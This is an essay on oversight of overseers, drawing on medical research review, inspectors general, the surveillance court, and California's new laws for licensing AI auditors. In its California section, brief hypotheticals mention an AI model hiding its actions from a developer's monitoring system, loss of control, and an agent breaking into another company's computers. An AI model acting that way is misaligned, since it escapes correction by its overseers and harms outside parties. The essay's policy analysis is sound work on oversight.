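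The ability to withdraw a licence gives overseers power over reviewers, and using it can affect every project those reviewers have approved. The best-known American example in medical research followed the death of Ellen Roche in 2001.

### Johns Hopkins, July 2001

Johns Hopkins did its federally funded research on people under an assurance, its written promise to OHRP to follow the rules. OHRP's team visited from 16 to 18 July, read the files of more than 60 studies and listened to recordings of two board meetings. On 19 July, OHRP (2001) suspended the assurance, which covered the medical school, the hospital and several affiliated institutions.

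According to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, the order affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants. Researchers needed OHRP's permission to enrol anyone new, and OHRP expected to give it rarely. People already in a study could continue only if that was in their own interest.

The university called the decision "unwarranted" and said it could be devastating for trials in progress (Associated Press, *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*, 2001). It also disputed OHRP's central finding, that its boards did not discuss most projects at their meetings, saying that a subcommittee identified the important issues beforehand. OHRP replied that the subcommittee had replaced the full board. The medical school's boards could not easily disprove this because they had no minutes for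 18 of their last 21 meetings.

The complete halt lasted three days. Hopkins submitted a plan on 21 July, and in a letter dated the next day OHRP (2001) restored the assurance with conditions. Low-risk studies could resume, and so could any study that a full board had properly discussed in the past year, as shown in the board's minutes. That released about 750 studies. The others had to wait until a board discussed them at a meeting. Hopkins agreed to add a fourth board and train its members, and had to report to OHRP every month.

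The suspension got results that letters had not. OHRP had written to Hopkins in October 2000 about several of the same weaknesses, including superficial yearly reviews. Hopkins replied that December, and OHRP had still not answered when Roche inhaled hexamethonium the following May. A prompt answer might not have saved her, because the university's paperwork did not show how little the boards discussed new projects. OHRP already had the power to suspend research, but it learned about this problem only when it visited, too late to help her.

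Hopkins made real changes, but nobody measured whether its volunteers became safer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Human Research Oversight Expands* (2001) reported that one aim of the shutdown was to show other institutions that OHRP would not tolerate lax oversight, even at the most eminent institution.

### Why the strongest powers are seldom used

Most of the researchers and patients affected by the Hopkins suspension had nothing to do with the asthma study. An official who orders such a halt can expect angry calls from patients, universities and members of Congress. If she does nothing, a disaster is unlikely that month. Between 2010 and 2021, OHRP's inspectors often found violations but never restricted a board.

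Operators notice when a penalty is never used. Suppose, with invented figures, that closure would cost a laboratory $10 million, but the regulator imposes it for only one breach in 1,000. The expected cost of a breach is $10,000. A $200,000 fine for one breach in four has an expected cost of $50,000, five times as much, so the smaller penalty is the stronger deterrent.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made graded penalties the basis of *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, then warnings, fines and prosecution, and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts low and moves up if the operator does not cooperate. Most cases should end near the bottom, because the operator knows that harsher measures will follow.

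This works only if the regulator is willing to impose tougher measures when milder ones fail. A rich company may treat fines as a running cost, and a timid regulator can keep sending warnings for years. Starting with mild measures also assumes there will be a second chance, which is a bad assumption when a single escape could kill thousands of people.

A containment institution can combine the two approaches. Graded penalties suit late reports and poor records. For a short list of events, such as a missing vial of a dangerous virus, the rules can stop the work automatically and leave officials to decide only when it may resume. Officials then don't need the courage to order a halt, though they may still need courage to maintain it. The rules should also specify what must continue during a halt, such as cooling a reactor, as OHRP's order did for enrolled patients.

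### Patrols and alarms

If a regulator has the power to act and does not use it, somebody else has to notice. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways Congress can supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to check the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

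In response to the complaint that Congress neglected oversight, McCubbins and Schwartz argued that its members sensibly preferred alarms to patrols. A patrol takes up legislators' time with decisions that bother nobody, and still misses most violations because it covers only a sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

OHRP relies on alarms too. About two-thirds of the inspections that GAO counted followed a complaint or another specific concern.

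Oversight that relies on complaints works badly when people don't know they are at risk. A volunteer cannot complain that a board failed to discuss her trial if she never sees the minutes, and neighbours of a laboratory may first learn of a leak when they fall ill. Organised groups also find it easier to complain than scattered individuals. A regulator that responds only to complaints may hear far more often from companies that find it too strict than from people it has failed to protect.

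Patrols are therefore more important for containment institutions than for most government offices. A patrol can also test the alarms, for example by calling the hotline with an invented complaint and seeing what happens to it.

### Who can stand last

Courts, legislatures, the press, whistleblowers and professional colleagues can all catch failures that official reviewers miss. All five had a chance to stop the Tuskegee syphilis study.

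*Professional colleagues* had the information first. Doctors published papers about the untreated men in medical journals from 1936, and almost none of their readers objected. Doctors' concern for their reputation costs the public nothing, and specialists recognise bad work that others would miss. But that concern cannot restrain a practice the profession considers normal.

Peter Buxtun, a whistleblower who worked for the Public Health Service, protested to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968. The Service convened a panel in 1969, which let the study continue. Insiders can reveal things that outsiders don't know to ask about, but they may know only part of what happened, and they risk their careers. Laws against retaliation usually help them only after they have lost their jobs.

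*The press* exposed the study after the panel had failed to stop it. Buxtun took the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972, and the government ended the study within months. Operators cannot dismiss reporters, and a newspaper needs no permission to investigate. But reporters need a source and a story that readers will follow, so they are much more likely to expose a scandal than a slow decline in the quality of reviews.

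Congress held hearings in 1973 and made review boards compulsory the next year. A legislature can demand documents, change the law and cut off money, and no other possible overseer can do all three. But its members have little time, and they may not want to embarrass a president of their own party.

*The courts* came last. Survivors and families sued in 1973, and the government settled for about $10 million. Judges have secure jobs and must give reasons, and they can give orders that even a president is expected to obey. But they can't act until somebody with the right to sue brings a case. By then the harm has often happened, and a judge may be reluctant to second-guess experts on a technical risk.

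The Tuskegee study ended because Buxtun could go to the press after the Service's own panel had failed to stop it. If a single reviewer had had the final say, he would have had nowhere else to take his complaint.

### Braithwaite's circle

Braithwaite draws a similar lesson for designing institutions. A corrupt guardian at the top of a hierarchy can protect everyone below, so he proposes arranging guardians in a circle where several others can check each one. A court can rule against an agency, an auditor can examine the court's spending, a legislature can question the auditor, and reporters can write about all of them.

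A corrupt guard in Hurwicz's circle of three had only one watcher to bargain with, but in Braithwaite's version he would have to bargain with many, some of whom could gain by exposing him.

The circle has drawbacks. Operators may have to answer the same questions five times, and guardians may shirk in the way Sagan described. The circle also gives less protection than it appears to if all the guardians rely on one source of information or money, as American inspectors general have discovered.

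### Who investigates the inspectors general?

Inspectors general report both to Congress and to the heads of the agencies they investigate. They can recommend changes but not order them. Congress created their umbrella body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), in 2008. CIGIE trains staff, sets standards and organises peer reviews.

Its Integrity Committee investigates IGs and their senior staff. Most of the committee's members are themselves IGs, joined by representatives of the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) describes how a complaint moves through it:

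1. A programme manager reads the complaint and decides whether it is frivolous and whether it concerns somebody the committee covers.
2. Three officials examine it: the committee's lawyer, a representative of the Justice Department, which takes criminal allegations, and one from the Office of Special Counsel, which takes illegal personnel practices such as retaliation.
3. The committee, which meets about every three weeks, can close the case, ask the accused official to respond, or refer it for investigation.
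4. Another IG's office investigates. The law allows 150 days, after which Congress must receive regular updates.
5. The accused official has 10 days to answer the draft report. The committee then decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and sends its findings to whoever appointed the official.

For the IGs of the largest agencies, the last step leads to the president, who does not have to follow the committee's recommendation.

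Between October 2020 and March 2025 the committee received 16,245 complaints. Of these, 460 (about one in 35) became cases and 15 (about one in 1,100) led to completed investigations. Some of those investigations did not substantiate the allegations.

Those figures do not show that the committee was protecting its colleagues, since a public complaints form attracts many messages that have nothing to do with an IG. But the committee could not show that it had discarded the right ones. Its standards required a lawyer to check every complaint that the programme manager considered frivolous, and its chair had dropped that check in January 2021 without recording the decision.

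A lawyer could review a random sample of the roughly 15,800 complaints that never became cases. If the lawyer read 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. That could still mean as many as 158 wrongly discarded complaints, about a third of the number that became cases, so a larger sample would be worth the effort.

GAO also examined five completed investigations, chosen for variety, so they may not be typical. The quickest took 427 days and the slowest 1,246. The investigating offices failed to send 37 of 90 monthly updates, and the committee told GAO that it could not force them to report. In four of the five cases, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' conclusions without fully explaining why. In one, investigators concluded that an official had probably abused his or her authority, and the committee disagreed without giving a reason.

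The committee had expected peer review to check the quality of these investigations. The investigating offices had agreed to tell the committee if a peer reviewer selected one of its cases. The committee had never received such a notice and had no process for reading the peer reviewers' results, so each body could assume that the other was checking.

CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including the return of the lawyer's check and fuller explanations when the committee disagrees with its investigators.

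### CIGIE's money

CIGIE gets most of its money from the IGs' offices, which pay it a share of their budgets. But it cannot spend the money until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, releases it. On 26 September 2025 the administration told CIGIE that it would get nothing for the financial year starting in October.

The effects spread beyond the council's own staff because CIGIE hosted the websites of 28 IGs. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) reports that at least 15 sites with whistleblower hotlines went offline. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, these sites were fire alarms, and one budget decision disabled them. Safeguards that seemed separate failed together because the IGs shared a web host that needed White House permission to spend.

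A White House statement that October said IGs had become corrupt and partisan and had in some cases lied to the public. According to CBS News, former IG Mark Greenblatt alleged that the administration was punishing CIGIE for an earlier review of an inspector appointed in President Trump's first term. The public evidence does not establish the administration's motive.

Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, objected within days and, in a letter to OMB, asked for an explanation and a prompt reversal. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, enough to run the council until 30 January 2026, and said it would review CIGIE's programmes. The senators' pressure may well have helped, since both had influence over matters the administration cared about. But the hotlines had already been down for weeks, and the council could face the same threat again when the money ran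 out.

CIGIE was still operating in July 2026, when leaders of the House oversight committee wrote to its chair about GAO's findings. By then it faced a bill to abolish it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2025* (2026). The bill would eliminate the Integrity Committee and move some of CIGIE's other work to OMB, according to *Oversight committee should reject legislation abolishing CIGIE*, a statement by CREW, which opposes the bill. A group of former IGs also wrote to Congress opposing it. In September, former leaders of CIGIE proposed reforming the council instead, according to Newhouse's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026).

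The bill's supporters can fairly say that the Integrity Committee is slow and that IGs should not judge one another with so little supervision, but moving work to OMB would fix neither problem. IGs investigate agencies that the president runs, so giving his budget office more control over them would weaken their independence. GAO's findings support repairing the committee, perhaps with more non-IG members, a small permanent team of investigators, and direct funding from Congress.

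### Institutions that work in secret

Every IG's hotline depends on someone who has seen something and is allowed to report it. In secret work very few people see anything, and those who do may commit a crime by telling a reporter. Secrecy also makes it hard for courts to review such work. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was watching them or certainly would, and they could not get that proof because the surveillance was secret.

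Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review secret surveillance. The chief justice selects its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts. To monitor an American as a suspected foreign agent, the FBI generally has to convince one of them that there is probable cause. The hearing is secret, and the government's lawyers normally appear alone. The target rarely finds out, and even if a prosecution follows, defence lawyers almost never read the application.

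From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That count understates the court's influence because many applications changed before approval. In 2013 the presiding judge reported that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions. Judges can question a weak argument, but they have no independent way to find out whether the FBI has left out a fact.

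The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, showed how serious that gap was. In December 2019 he published a review of four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Four different judges had approved them. Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's relationship with the CIA and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation, but he did not accept its explanations for the errors.

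One politically charged case could have been an exception, so Horowitz's office looked at others. For each application, FBI agents were supposed to keep a file with a document supporting every factual claim. In March 2020 the office reported on 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or claims that the file did not support, with an average of about 20 per application.

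Many of these problems were small, such as a wrong date. The Justice Department's own review concluded that very few were material and that the surveillance had still been justified. The sample was not random, so it gives no reliable error rate for all applications. But checking claims against a file cannot reveal facts the agent left out, and omissions had been among the worst faults in the Page case.

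The department's own earlier reviews had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, even though field offices knew in advance which ones the reviewers would read. The FBI had not used those results to look for a wider pattern. After Horowitz's first report, the court publicly ordered the FBI to explain how it would make its applications accurate, and the department conceded that at least two of the four applications on Page lacked enough evidence.

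### Substitutes for publicity

The best-supported substitute is an inspector who can read the secret records and publish an account of what went wrong. Horowitz found errors that the judges had missed, and he could describe them without revealing most of the intelligence. This method depends on the inspector having access to the records and keeping his job, and the president can fire him.

A legislative committee with security clearances can do similar work with more political weight. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent years reading CIA records about the agency's detention and interrogation of suspected terrorists. In 2014 it published a summary which found that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, Congress and the public. But the CIA's own inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly gained access to a computer network set aside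 for the committee's staff. A committee therefore needs protection from the body it is investigating when it works on that body's computers.

An opponent with a security clearance can argue against the government in a closed hearing. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers from a panel to do this in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. This should help with legal arguments, though there is less public evidence of its effect. It would do little about false or missing facts unless the outside lawyer could also read the FBI's files.

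Publishing secret decisions after a delay lets outsiders correct them, although too late for the people first affected. For years, more than a dozen of the surveillance court's judges approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned of it in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. In 2015 an appeals court that had heard from both sides ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress ended it. A rule requiring the release of each important decision after a fixed period, with operational details removed, would let critics test the reasoning without relying on dangerous, illegal leaks.

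A secret containment institution could start with the first of these substitutes. An inspector whom its director cannot dismiss would choose files at random and without notice, compare what reviewers were told with the original records, and interview staff about anything missing. Each year she would publish how many errors she found, how serious they were, and any refusal to let her see a file. Outsiders would still have to trust her, but a second inspector from another institution could recheck a few of her files.

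## Judging a whole arrangement: licensed auditors for AI developers

Anyone in California can set up as an AI auditor today, and no public body is specifically responsible for judging their work. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that will begin to change this, and in November his administration proposed going much further. Here the AI developer is the operator, the auditor is the first-order reviewer, and a state agency is to become the second-order reviewer that AI has so far lacked. The scheme is only half built, so its weak points are still easy to fix.

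### Which rules bind anyone

| Instrument | Content | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | A state agency must write criteria for recognising expert auditors by 1 January 2028 | The agency, and later the auditors it recognises. No developer has to hire one |
| AB 1405, California | A public register of AI auditors, with rules of conduct | Auditors, from 1 January 2029 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits | Large frontier developers, from 2028 |
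| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Six technology companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Federal testing requirements, with outside evaluators inside leading developers | No, it is still a bill |
| California's November recommendations | Licensed auditors, compulsory testing and emergency shutdown orders | No, they need legislation |

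Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a July survey of American policy, identifies the Illinois law as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. California will supervise auditors but not require developers to hire them. Its conduct rules cover audits of compliance with "state law", which presumably means California law, so they might not apply to an auditor checking a San Francisco company's compliance with Illinois law.

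Nothing at the federal level is compulsory. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. His executive order of June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. The FRONTIER Act has some support in both parties. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports it and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has called for a committee vote. A separate House discussion draft would require outside audits but would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

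### What California's two laws require

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an entry in the news site's bill database, reproduces the law as enacted. The law gives the main job to the Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration. The agency must publish criteria for designating an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading applications and cybersecurity lapses.

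Successive drafts offered developers less and less in return for an audit. Under an early draft, a developer sued over an injury could have defended itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. Under a later one, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could rebut it. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence. A lenient certificate is therefore much less likely to shield a careless company, but companies have also lost their main reason to volunteer for an audit.

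The legislature also changed who would oversee the auditors. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission with four-year terms. The governor would have appointed five members, including two from businesses that develop or use AI. The other seats would have gone to the Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or people they chose. Leaving the work to the agency instead keeps company representatives from being among the decision-makers, but it also means that all the decision-makers ultimately answer to the governor.

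AB 1405 concerns conduct. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only a registered auditor may sell or carry out a "covered" audit from 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A group that tests what a model can do, without judging the company's compliance, could probably carry on unregistered. The main rules for registered auditors are these:

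- They must refuse an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An ordinary fee does not count as such an interest.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a safeguard they designed for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
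- The audit report must describe material gaps in the evidence or access they had.
- They must keep their supporting records for at least 10 years.
- They may not stop or punish employees who report the firm's own violations to the authorities.

An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version ends the ban when the audit does, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and start negotiating for work with the client the next working day. Patent examiners' leniency toward future employers is a reason to restore the 12-month ban.

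Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares them from following two similar sets of rules, but the board's experience is with accounts rather than AI models.

Registration does not test competence. An applicant supplies contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words and an account of the standards it applies. The law requires auditors to have the necessary skills, but no official has to confirm this before they register. Auditors must show their state registration number in all their advertising. The agency has to publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may never read it. GAO's fake ethics board was also registered, and a real company sent it a trial to review.

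### What would happen to a serious finding

Suppose that in 2029 a registered auditor discovers that a developer's monitoring system often fails to notice when a model hides what it is doing. Under the two laws, events would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer has chosen to commission the audit and has picked the auditor. It could lawfully have done neither.
2. The auditor describes the fault in her report, suggests a remedy where appropriate and gives the report to the developer. She has no duty to send it to the agency or publish it.
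3. The developer decides what to do. Neither law makes it repair the fault, although another Californian law requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.
4. The developer can hire somebody else next time.

If the auditor leaves the fault out of her report, one of her colleagues can complain. The agency may then investigate, give her a chance to put things right or contest the charge, and remove her from the register.

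The laws therefore do more to protect developers from careless auditors than to protect the public when a developer ignores sound audit findings. They also rely on complaints, which few people would be in a position to make. Outsiders will not usually see the audit report, and a developer has little reason to object to one that is too favorable. SB 813 requires IVOs to report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found.

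### The November recommendations

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. CalMatters attributes them to a panel of four experts, but according to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed the report after consulting the four and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and regulatory design; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute. The authorship matters because the report recommends a larger version of a scheme that the agency already runs.

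The proposals include the following:

- The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise.
- Officials would consider assigning auditors to developers, in place of letting developers hire them.
- The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.
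- Contractors and former employees would gain the protection that the law now gives to employees who blow the whistle on AI risks.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, where they now have 15 days.
- Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that use.
- Officials could order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

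UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system to order a shutdown. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order.

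Existing state law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have come close to that threshold, so officials would probably have had to argue that it involved a loss of control. They might have hesitated, as OHRP has before suspending research. A short list of automatic triggers, such as an agent breaking into an outside company's computers, would leave less to their judgement.

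The wider whistleblower protection addresses a practical problem, because dismissed researchers are among the people best placed to describe a company's failings, and contractors may see the same records as employees. The surcharge is a stranger idea. It would not pay for audits or for supervising auditors, and a tax on audit fees gives a developer another reason to prefer a cheap audit. That incentive would matter less if audits were compulsory and the state set their minimum content.

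None of this was law in early December. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he promised to move quickly. Newsom had already ordered agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, though the press release gave no earlier date for either one.

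Wiblin, who supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks Congress is unlikely to override it soon and considers a court challenge the larger risk. He also notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of the state legislature. But the legislature might pass the popular parts first. In a statement quoted by CalMatters, Becerra promised incident reporting and shutdown authority but did not mention licensing auditors. With only those two powers, a state could stop a model but would rely heavily on the developer to say when that was necessary.

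### Two more demanding designs

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, grades audits on four levels of assurance. These range from examining a system for a limited period to running continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level as an early goal for the most advanced developers.

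California's enacted laws have no such grades. An auditor who interviewed staff for a week and one who read logs for six months could both sign the required statement that they had followed the law. Their reports would have to describe the different limits of their audits, but a customer told only that the company had "passed a registered audit" would not know which kind it was. AB 1405 requires a cooling-off period only for people moving from the developer to the auditor, while Brundage and colleagues recommend one in both directions.

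Anthropic, which would undergo the audits, has proposed stronger publication rules than California enacted. Under the proposed framework, which the Assembly Committee's analysis quotes, an evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report and have access to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review that included any disagreement about the level of risk and an opinion on whether the redactions were justified. She would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish criticism of the developer's conduct. AB 1405 requires none of this, and although an auditor can negotiate for the right to publish, a developer can choose an auditor who doesn't ask for it.

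### The California scheme, question by question

In the table, "answered" means a rule settles the matter, even if badly. Section numbers beginning 8898 are from SB 813, and those beginning 11549 are from AB 1405.

| Question | As enacted | As proposed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | *Partly answered.* The developer picks its auditor; the agency can end a designation (8898.1(b)) or a registration (11549.84(a)) | *Partly answered.* The state could revoke licences, but would only consider assigning auditors |
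| Pay | *Answered.* The developer may pay market rates, but not for a particular result (8898.1(c)(2)(C)) | *Partly answered.* The surcharge implies that developers would go on paying; who would set the fee is unclear |
| Access | *Partly answered.* Auditors have no right of access, but must report material gaps (11549.83(d)(1)(E)) | *Partly answered.* Auditors would have "sufficient" access, a term that needs a definition |
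| Referral | *Open.* No developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit (8898.4(a)(3)) | *Partly answered.* Testing would be compulsory, but accounts differ on whether for all developers or only major ones |
| Testing of auditors | *Partly answered.* The agency may investigate complaints (11549.84(a)(1)) and receives yearly reports on methods (8898.3(a)) | *Partly answered.* Weak auditors could lose their licences; the announced proposals include no repeat tests |
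| Force of findings | *Open.* The report goes to the developer (11549.83(d)(1)), and no clause requires a repair | *Partly answered.* Regulators would receive unredacted findings and could act in an emergency; the response to lesser faults is less clear |
| Last resort | *Partly answered.* The agency can refer an auditor to the Attorney General (11549.84(a)(2)) | *Answered for shutdowns.* A developer could challenge the order in court |

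The proposals would improve nearly every row. Sending unredacted findings to regulators may be the most valuable change, because a developer could not then hide those findings by changing auditors.

The state should assign auditors, rather than only consider doing so. Rif Saurous of METR, which takes no money from developers, told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. A ban on fees that depend on the result does not address this pressure. State assignment would relieve it if the law also guaranteed the auditor access.

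The agency also needs a way to find bad audits without waiting for a complaint. Because there are so few frontier developers, it could check every audit instead of a sample. If five companies each had one audit a year, a small team could repeat one important test from every audit and plant a known fault in a few. The team would need its own access to the models, which the legislature should write into law at the same time as the auditors' access.

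Money could be the tightest limit. In August 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the AB 1405 scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The entire federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to the White House. California's agency could also decline if a governor lost interest, and requiring it to publish its checks on auditors every year would make a decline easier to see.

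### Is the science good enough to license anyone?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers government meetings, the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, argued that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a register would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. The final law partly reflects this objection, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

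A supporter at the same hearing compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on, but accountants have detailed rules for what a company's figures should contain, and nobody has equivalent rules for how dangerous a model may be. A better reply is that the audits will happen anyway. Illinois will require them from 2028, and developers already hire evaluators or give them access, so waiting for better science would leave those audits unsupervised.

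Much of an auditor's work also does not require measuring danger. An official can check whether the auditor read the logs she claims to have read, disclosed her financial ties, or noticed that the released model was not the one the developer had tested. Licences could cover these factual questions first and extend to judgements about risk as methods improve. The public may mistake a licence for factual checks for a guarantee that the auditor has also judged the risk, so every report should state which of the two jobs the auditor did.

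Anthropic has changed its position on timing. In 2024 it argued that the right standards were not obvious and should be found by trying out a testing system. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding tests modelled on aviation, with power to block or reverse a release. In the passages the Assembly Committee quotes, he argues that the risks have arrived. That is a reason to act urgently, but it does not show that the tests have become reliable.

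Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. They may both be right, since vague audit requirements make token audits more likely. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the work. Sharing results would expose token audits better than more paperwork would.

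### Would licensing favour the incumbents?

Compulsory testing can favour large companies. Illinois guards against this by exempting developers below its revenue threshold. California's enacted laws require no audits, so they cannot yet have this effect, but the November proposals could. Newsom's press release refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The legislature would do better to limit expensive tests to those major developers and apply only a few duties, such as reporting serious incidents, to every company.

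Licensing can also entrench the first auditors. Registration fees are capped at the reasonable cost of running the register, but if only 20 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole estimated cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could absorb that, but a university group could not. Public money, or fees that rise with an auditor's income, would avoid the problem.

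CalCompute, a public supply of computing power, might also help new auditors if the state let them use it for audits. Small auditors would then have less need to ask the companies they examine for computing power.

SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups on its criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have a reason to object when one of them proposes a standard that only its own product can meet, but much less reason to object to a standard that suits all of them and keeps out everyone else. The agency should therefore publish who proposed each requirement and which smaller companies and auditors it consulted.
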